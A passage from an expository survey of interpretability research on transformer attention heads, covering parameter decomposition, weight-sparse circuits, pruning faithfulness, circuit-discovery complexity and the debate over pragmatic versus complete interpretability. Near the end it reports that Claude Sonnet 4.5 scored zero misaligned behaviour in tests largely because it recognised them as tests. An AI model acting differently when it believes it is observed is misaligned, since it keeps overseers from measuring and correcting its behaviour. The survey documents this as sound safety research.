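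Simplifying the query-key side has also been difficult. When He and colleagues gave Lorsa's queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads, its accuracy fell sharply. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from units that each compare one query direction with one key direction. They struggled to get the normalized error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active units well below the head dimension. About a thousand induction units accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more units didn't help. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of such units may not be enough. So even when a Lorsa unit has one clear output, its query-key form may be as hard to describe as the original head's.

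### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition takes the weights apart instead of training a substitute for the layer. Researchers developed it at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the first decomposition of a whole language model by this approach. The model has four layers with six heads each and 67 million parameters. Each of its weight matrices, apart from the embeddings, becomes a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder:

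W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + remainder

A piece reads along v_c and writes along u_c. In W_Q, u_c contributes to the queries of all six heads in the layer, so a piece can belong to several heads.

A matrix has infinitely many such splits, and the method chooses among them by removing pieces. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, and training pushes these estimates as low as possible. The model's predictions must also change little when any combination of unimportant pieces is partly or fully removed, so training includes a search for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most.

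This requirement is stricter than requiring only that all the unimportant pieces can be removed together. Two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing one is not. Both then count as important. The requirement also discourages needlessly splitting one general piece into many narrow ones. If a hundred narrow pieces replaced it, with only one marked as important at a time, the others could stay switched on and make the output far too strong. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

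### One query piece in several heads

Splitting W_Q and W_K into pieces turns each attention score into a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, much like the feature expansion. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which gives 720 pairs per head, compared with about 604 million for the GPT-2 small dictionary. But the decomposed model is very small, and its second layer uses far fewer pieces in total than any of its other layers.

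One query piece in this layer is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens, and one key piece at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, the two interact most strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. The researchers conclude that attending to the previous token is a behaviour distributed across heads. The heads seem to read from largely different subspaces, which could let the layer move more information than one head can carry, though this evidence is weak.

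The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, and different heads use this pair to attend over different distances. A more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works mainly in one head and less in another, where it matches key pieces for "it" and "there". The match with "it" is too broad, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

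The previous-token result is the closest so far to a confirmed case of attention superposition, but it does not meet the researchers' own definition. They use the term only for a layer that spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads, and they don't claim to have found one. The behaviour would not fit Luger and colleagues' description either, because one head in this layer is a recognisable previous-token head by itself. The removal experiment also has another possible explanation. A piece that is active almost everywhere could act as a constant from which each head separately builds its preference for nearby positions. Removing it would then disrupt all those heads even if they did not work together.

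### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Parameter decomposition has a stronger claim to faithfulness than the other methods because it keeps the original architecture and all its nonlinear steps. With every piece and the remainder switched on, it is the original model. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use are marked as important at each token. It is harder to show that these are the pieces the model really uses at that token.

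| Pieces switched on, without the remainder | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures cover the MLPs as well as attention, so they don't show how well the method captures attention alone. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v_c or against it.

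The search for damaging combinations is the most demanding test. The researchers measured the difference between the original and altered predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They argue that a decomposition need not withstand every possible combination. But without an agreed limit on the search, whether the pieces pass can depend on how many steps it runs.

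## Training transformers to have simple heads

Most of the methods above describe heads produced by ordinary training. Researchers can also change the training to make the heads easy to describe, but this results in a different model, whose heads may not work like those of the models people use.

### Models that convert into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that convert directly into Python programs. At each position, the residual stream stores a list of named variables, starting with the token and its position. Each variable has its own slot, so features do not overlap. A head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and writes its result to a new slot.

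The query-key form becomes a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so each query value matches exactly one key value. The head puts all its attention on the nearest matching token, or on the first token if none matches. These yes-or-no choices are hard to train directly, so the researchers trained probabilities over the choices instead, gradually sharpened them, and kept the most probable choice at the end.

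A model with two layers of one head each learned induction on short sequences of letters and numbers. In its program, the first head is a list of rules such as "at position 4, attend to position 3". The second head matches the current letter with the letters the first head stored.

The program computes exactly what the model computes, but it can still be hard to understand. A program for sorting short sequences has about 300 lines, and one of its heads attends to a 1 at early positions and to a 4 at late ones, which is a rule of thumb rather than a sorting method. The best programs were over 99 per cent accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks with at most 16 tokens. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they were less accurate than standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training, because a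 person could write a perfect program of the same form for many of these tasks.

Later work continued to constrain the architecture. A fixed procedure also converts Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025) into code. Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead recover their model's program by symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit what the trained parts compute.

### Holding most weights at zero

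In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a design close to GPT-2's but forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron or head can then read from only a few of the residual stream's dimensions, which the researchers call channels.

After every step, the training procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100 per cent and usually falls during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations, including the entries of queries, keys and values, and set the rest to zero.

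In an ordinary head, the entries of queries and keys can be mixed in ways that change no score, so individual entries are arbitrary. In a sparse head, almost any such mixing would fill in zeros of W_Q and W_K and break the sparsity limit. A single query entry is therefore no longer arbitrary, apart from its scale, and can have a meaning of its own.

Most of the models have eight layers, a width of 2,048 and a head dimension of 16, and all were trained on Python code. The models keep one part dense, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, like the one in Elhage and colleagues' model without heads. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store those pairs.

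### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The parts of a circuit, called nodes, are single neurons, single entries of a query, key or value, and single reads from or writes to a channel. Each connection between nodes is one nonzero weight.

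Each node has a switch that, when closed, freezes the node at its average value over the training data. The switches are much like the gates that Huang and colleagues used to shorten their programs. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training closes as many switches as it can while keeping the loss on the task at about 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 0.86. The same switches apply to every prompt and position, so the circuit covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

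### A head that closes quotations

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the quote classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
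2. In a later layer, one head reads the detector into one entry of its keys and the classifier into one entry of its values.
3. At the last token, the matching query entry has the same positive value in every prompt. The attention score therefore depends only on the key, and is highest at the opening mark.
4. The head copies the classifier's value from there. Its sign determines which closing mark gains probability.

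For example, suppose the score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, and the classifier is 1 at a double opening mark, −1 at a single one, and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) ≈ 0.95 of the attention, so the head writes 0.95 if the mark is double and −0.95 if it is single.

This description accounts for every number the head needs to do the task. None of the descriptions of language-model heads in earlier sections does that. It is less complete for ordinary code. When the researchers held the query entry constant across the whole training distribution, the loss rose about 18 per cent as much as it did when they removed the output altogether. The parts of the circuit also have other connections, which presumably serve other behaviours.

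| Task | Parts of the circuit counted | All connections of those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 2 neurons, 1 query-key entry, 1 value entry | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 4 query-key entries, 3 value entries | 100 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 channels | 283 |

The circuit for variables is similar to induction. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head matches the name and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues think someone might find the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that the other two would be hard to find this way.

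The researchers used the list circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. One of the circuit's heads spreads its attention evenly, so it averages a signal present at opening brackets. A later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. But one bracket in 10 tokens gives the same average as two in 20, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

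### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits further but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

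Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of this extra computation is inherent, because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero entries do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion outside them. Training also requires computing an update for every zero weight, to determine which ones should become nonzero again.

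### When pruning changes the head

A small circuit is informative only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

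Pruning also changed what a head appeared to do. In one full model, a head attends from the end of a sentence to the person's name, which the model needs to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, so a reader of the circuit would conclude that the head has no preference for names. The circuit still works because the only value entries left are active on names, so an average over the whole sentence carries the person's gender.

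Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun from either Leo's gender or the opposite of Mia's. The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must usually rely on the first name. Pruning often produced a circuit that failed on nearly all of these same-gender prompts.

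Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Most of these experiments set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but Drori found that it usually gave much larger ones, with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun. The figure of 16 therefore comes from comparing the smallest circuits that can do a task, which may not be the ones the models use. The quotation circuit has more support, because Gao and colleagues checked its nodes by hand with interventions. They acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test that showed how incomplete the minimal account of induction heads is.

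In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete a single weight, have a language model write a rule for where the deletion matters, and test the rule on new text. This method uses neither tasks nor pruning. About 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. They tested only MLP weights, so the figures may differ for heads.

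### Two heads for indirect objects

A model can also have simple heads because its task is simple. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained tiny models on a symbolic version of indirect object identification. Each sequence contains two different names, then one of them again, then a marker. At the marker, the model must give the name that appeared only once. After "John, Mary, Mary", the answer is "John".

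A model with one layer, two heads and a width of 8 always got this right. With only one head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. This failure can be explained if the model treats all names alike. The query always comes from the same marker, so the head gives the three names fixed weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the head copies names, it needs w₁ > w₂ + w₃ when the second name is repeated, and w₂ > w₁ + w₃ when the first is. Adding these gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible because attention weights can't be negative. If the head suppresses names instead, names that are not in the sequence get the highest scores.

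Two heads can solve the task by adding the first two names and subtracting the third, so that the repeated name cancels. The trained heads roughly do this. The first head's output points towards the sum of the two names, and the second head's output points towards the right name minus the wrong one. When Adhikari gave all the names the same vector, the first head attended to the first two names and the second mostly to the third.

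With distinct names, the second head also attends, on average, to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. Adhikari concludes that the head finds the unrepeated name. But in a one-layer model, a position's score depends only on the position and the name there, so the head cannot detect a repetition directly. The pattern must come from the softmax normalizing over names with unequal scores, and may therefore be specific to the six names in the experiment. Training used all 60 possible sequences, which left none for testing.

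GPT-2 small uses many more heads for this task, spread over several layers and including the induction heads and name movers described earlier. Adhikari suggests that the circuit is more complicated because GPT-2 small also has to do many other things. The task was also harder for GPT-2 small, since *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested it on English sentences rather than a fixed pattern of symbols.

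### Whether simple models explain ordinary ones

The main objection to this approach is that a simple model can solve a task differently from the model people use, so understanding one may reveal little about the other. The contrast with GPT-2 small illustrates this problem.

One reply is that the simple model is worth understanding for its own sake. According to Leo Gao's 2025 forum post on the paper, the main hope is to train one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn from it how cognition works in general. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but that the researchers accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

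Gao and colleagues also suspect that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. Both predict mostly the same tokens poorly, and both fail on long nested lists. The failure on nested lists is the better evidence, because the researchers predicted it from the circuit. But models that behave alike can still use different mechanisms, as the six RASP algorithms for the same task showed.

A more direct reply is to tie a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention layer and MLP. The training rewards the sparse model for making the same predictions as the dense one when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then changed the quote classifier in a sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much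 more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These two tests show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a direction the bridge can find, but not that its heads work like the sparse head, which matches a detector and copies a classifier. To save computation, Gao and colleagues propose bridging large models only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal.

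Further training can also simplify an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every link between a query and a key a gate that is either open or closed. Training then closed as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
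| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Before this training, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a string; afterwards they needed 9. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", the number of heads carrying most of the influence from "large" to "small" fell from more than forty to five. The training makes it much easier to find the heads that matter, the step that head loadings address in Haiku. But the gates make attention patterns sparse, not weights, so the query-key form of each remaining head is as hard to read as before. The further training also reorganizes the model, so the nine heads may not do what the original 61 did.

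Progress towards larger sparse models has been slow. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Under the same forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could reach circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if all goes well, and say that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

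## How descriptions grow with the size of the model

Researchers have described attention heads in models ranging from one with a single head to a commercial system. They tested these descriptions in different ways, so the results can't be compared directly.

| Model | What researchers described | Sense of "exact" | Measure of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models | Eigenvalue signs of the query-key forms | Lossless algebra | None needed | Equal numbers of each sign in all 9,512 heads |
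| Two-layer model | Two induction heads | Intervention | Share of a loss gap recovered | 35% for the minimal rule, up to 91% for longer accounts |
| One head | Finding the largest of four numbers | Proof | Proved accuracy against the true 99.9% | 95% for the cubic proof, at most 70% for cheaper ones |
| Small transformers with up to four layers | The whole model as a program | Rewriting, then short rules | Share of inputs with matching predictions | At least 90% on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks |
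| GPT-2 small | Output features of each head | Short rules | Precision and recall | About 100 rules fit most features well |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Dimensions that heads use in two tasks | Intervention | Attention moved by an exchange | 5 to 13 of 128 dimensions move part or most of it |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Single attention scores | Rewriting and intervention | Error terms, changes in the answer | Answers changed as expected, but no general rule |
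| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four heads on all kinds of text | Informal rules | No overall measure | Partial descriptions with unexplained exceptions |
| Four-layer language model | All weight matrices as rank-one pieces | Rewriting and intervention | Rise in loss | 2.71 to 2.84 with unimportant pieces partly removed |
| Weight-sparse code model | The circuit that closes quotations | Short rule and intervention | Loss on the task | 12 nodes and 9 connections are enough |

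Nobody has yet found a short description of a large model's heads that leaves little error on ordinary text. A larger model usually has more features, a wider residual stream, more layers and a longer context, and each affects the descriptions differently.

### Features

A dictionary of n features gives each head n² pairs of a query feature and a key feature. The dictionaries for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, which gives 604 million pairs per head. The dictionary that Luger and colleagues use for Haiku has 10 million features, which gives up to 10¹⁴ pairs per head, about 166,000 times as many. Storing the interaction for each of those pairs in two bytes would take up to 200 terabytes per head.

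Nobody has to store them all, because they can be computed from the features' query and key vectors. If the head dimension is 128, these vectors contain 2.56 billion numbers in total. Storing only the vectors saves a great deal of space but doesn't make the head easier to understand.

Because only a few features are active at each token, a single attention score in GPT-2 small has only about 150 to 5,000 terms. If 200 features of the larger dictionary were active at each token, a score would have 40,000 terms, while the full table has 2.5 billion times as many.

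But a rule for the whole head has to cover pairs that don't appear in the text being analysed. A billion scores with 40,000 terms each would cover at most 40 per cent of the 10¹⁴ pairs, even if no pair appeared twice. Most of the remaining pairs probably don't matter, because the two features seldom occur together or hardly interact. This is difficult to check because many small terms can add up to a large change in attention.

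### Width

GPT-3 has width 12,288 and head dimension 128, so each head has 3.1 million query and key weights, 32 times as many as a head in GPT-2 small. The head's query-key form, written out in full, is 256 times as large as in GPT-2 small. The table of scores for every pair of tokens stays the same size because both models have the same vocabulary.

The programs that Huang and colleagues extract don't get more lines as the model's width grows, but some of their variables could get longer. If an MLP's output passes through a head into another MLP, the program may have to store that output as a list with as many entries as the model's width. None of the finished programs contained such a list. Language models have many paths of this kind, so programs extracted from them might grow with width.

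The number of dimensions a head uses for one task depends more on the task than on the model's width. In Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, three dimensions were enough for choosing among four letters. Proofs that assume the worst case are more sensitive to model size. In the rough calculation for the head that finds the largest number, the worst-case error was 181 times the typical error, and this ratio would rise to about 6,100 with GPT-2 small's dimensions.

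### Depth

Any description that lists separate paths through a model grows fastest with depth. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 33³² ≈ 4 × 10⁴⁸ paths, not counting the MLPs.

Program length also depends on how the translation treats MLPs. Huang and colleagues prove that an exact translation can keep the MLPs whole. The program for a model with four layers of four heads then shrinks from 16 million lines to about 330,000, and the program for GPT-2 small has about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lines. For one model, pruning cut the 16 million lines to three, but only because its task has a very short solution.

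Describing each layer's output before moving on to the next, as Kamath and colleagues did for Haiku, avoids the need to list paths. The number of steps then grows in proportion to depth, but errors can build up. If each layer's description preserves 99 per cent of the relevant information and the losses multiply, 89 per cent is left after 12 layers and 38 per cent after 96. If each preserves 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent is left after 96 layers. Real losses may not multiply this way, because later layers may correct some errors or be unaffected by them.

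Finding which parts of a model depend on one another also takes less computation than listing paths. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of locations examined and the square of the width. With one location for each attention layer and each MLP, GPT-2 small has 24 locations, which form 276 pairs with about 163 million possible connections. Doubling both the depth and the width would multiply the computation by about 16. The resulting graph shows which outputs influence which, but not why a head attends where it does.

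### Context

In a longer text, attention is divided among more positions. The second column of the next table gives the score at which a token receives 90 per cent of the attention when all the others score 0. The third column assumes a head that attends evenly to every token and a description that predicts each score with a random error of standard deviation 1. It gives the typical error for the token whose weight the description overestimates most.

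| Competing tokens | Score needed for 90% of attention | Largest overestimate when attention is even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | About 4 times the true weight |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | About 16 times |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | About 50 times |

The required score grows slowly, and a head that puts most of its attention on one token is easy to describe even in a long text. The same errors in the competing scores would lower that token's predicted weight only from 0.90 to about 0.85. But a description of a head that spreads its attention widely could easily pick out tokens that don't matter. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that attend over long distances than on other heads. They suggest using these heads to find out how a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, guides a model throughout.

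### How many relations a head can store

A head's weights limit how much arbitrary detail its attention can contain. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Micah Adler, 2025) studies how many relations of the form "token A attends to token B" one attention layer can store. The layer must identify the right pairs in any selection of tokens, and its designer may choose the weights freely.

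The simplest limit comes from counting. With m tokens there are m(m − 1) possible relations, and a layer that can store any set of r of them needs a different setting of its weights for each set. If the layer's heads have a total key dimension D and each weight carries b usable bits, then

2b × d_model × D ≥ log₂ (number of ways to choose r relations from m(m − 1))

leaving out a small constant. For large m, the required D therefore grows roughly as r/d_model times a logarithm.

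A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 query and key weights. If each weight has 16 usable bits, the head can store at most about 98,000 arbitrary relations among 50,000 tokens. With 2 usable bits per weight, the limit is about 10,000. Any further relations must follow from some pattern, such as matching every token with itself.

Adler also explains why a layer might need several heads even if each token attends to only one other. Because the token vectors overlap, a head that handles more targets collects more interference. In Adler's design, a single head needs a dimension proportional to (m/d_model)² log m. Dividing the tokens among m/d_model heads reduces the total dimension to (m/d_model) log m. For GPT-2 small's vocabulary and width, this is a reduction by a factor of about 65, though softmax makes the reduction smaller and another single-head design might need a smaller dimension.

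Adler tested the advantage on a layer with an MLP and 6,144 of GPT-2's token vectors. The layer had to learn a fixed partner for each token, then find that partner in one of 16 slots and report the other token stored there. With a total key dimension of 512, layers with several heads reached nearly perfect accuracy. Single-head layers either reached about 81 per cent or failed completely.

Adler's design divides tokens among heads arbitrarily, so a complete description of one head would be a list of unrelated tokens and their targets. Trained heads often have themes, because many relations in language follow patterns. But the design shows that a simple task doesn't guarantee a simple description of each head.

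Longer contexts also require more dimensions in this analysis. The right key outscores the others by about half the square root of the head dimension, or 4 for a 64-dimensional head. This lead gives it 73 per cent of the attention against 20 other tokens but only 5 per cent against 1,000. The required head dimension therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of the context length. This assumes that queries and keys have a fixed scale, but a trained head can also widen the gap by using larger weights.

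### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too long. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test each one and find the smallest that performs a task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examine whether a better search method could avoid testing every subset.

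Adolfi and colleagues study MLPs, with single neurons as the parts. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of a given size that reproduces its output on even one input is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in manageable time as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and under the five standard kinds of approximation they consider. Finding a small circuit that works on all inputs belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

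A quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal and is easy to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known part whose removal breaks it. The empty circuit fails and the whole network succeeds, so if parts are added one at a time, in any order, at least one of them must turn failure into success. The circuit built up to and including that part is quasi-minimal. A binary search finds such a part among 144 in about eight tests, but the resulting circuit may contain many parts it doesn't need.

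Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a circuit can pass a stricter check, that no single part can be removed, and still not be the smallest. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of its parts' values, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and it always equals x₂. One part has the value x₂, and two others have the value x₁. These three make a correct circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller one that works. With 144 parts, finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed could take about 10,000 tests, and that circuit could still be much larger than the smallest one.

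These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their results apply to transformers only through the MLPs, because they didn't analyse attention heads.

### Very wide random layers

Large systems are sometimes easier to describe statistically than small ones. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the distribution of an attention layer's outputs as its width approaches infinity, assuming random weights and a head dimension that grows with the width.

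For many other kinds of layer, the outputs approach a normal distribution. Earlier researchers obtained the same result for attention by assuming infinitely many heads, or by dividing the scores by the dimension instead of its square root. Dividing by the dimension makes all scores shrink to zero, so the head attends evenly to everything.

Sakai and colleagues keep the usual square-root scaling of the attention scores and a finite number of heads. The scores then stay random however wide the layer is, so two infinitely wide layers with different random weights still attend to different tokens. The outputs follow a normal distribution when the scores are fixed, but not when the scores vary.

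This result could provide a baseline for the random part of a head's weights. It also suggests that the typical-case estimates Wu and colleagues developed for wide MLPs would have to track the scores if extended to attention. But it describes layers before training, so it can't be used to identify which words a trained head has learned to match.

### Whether completeness is the right aim

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who worked on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. The counts above don't refute this view, because a complete account could use structure that a list of pairs or paths misses.

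The best argument for completeness is that partial descriptions fail in places nobody thought to check. One example is the unexpected cut-off at 1986 in Haiku's line-width head. Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness in vision models, where tiny changes to the input broke circuits that had seemed faithful on samples. They consider guarantees essential because people want to use circuits for safety. Their guarantees cover every input within a chosen region, but existing tools can provide them only for fairly small networks.

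Others accept incomplete explanations that let people predict or change what a model does. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. The minimal account of induction describes trained heads poorly, but the idea still guided the design of new systems.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of work that directly helps make advanced AI safe. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and doesn't want everyone else to stop doing it.

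*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but largely because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The paper stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. Nanda, who leads the team behind the paper, also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

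The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also supports its approach. The team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but it couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a given improvement made possible. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Some of the error measures in the first table are similarly hard to interpret. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is precise, but nobody knows which questions about the model a description with that much error can answer reliably.

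A reply called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that usefulness will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods require extra resources, and researchers compare them with methods that don't use the model's internals. The work that scores well in this comparison survives, but it may not be the work that explains the most. A reader of DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before the theory existed. Another answered that most progress comes from small steps.

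In 2026, Luger and colleagues were still pursuing the ambitious goal of finding simple units that faithfully reconstruct an attention layer, and they said they were optimistic about interpreting attention.

The Sonnet example supports both sides to some extent. The researchers corrected a misleading safety test without knowing how the model recognises tests, as the pragmatic view predicts. But they only partly suppressed that recognition, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour could be higher than 8 per cent. It is hard to say how much higher without a fuller account of the mechanism.
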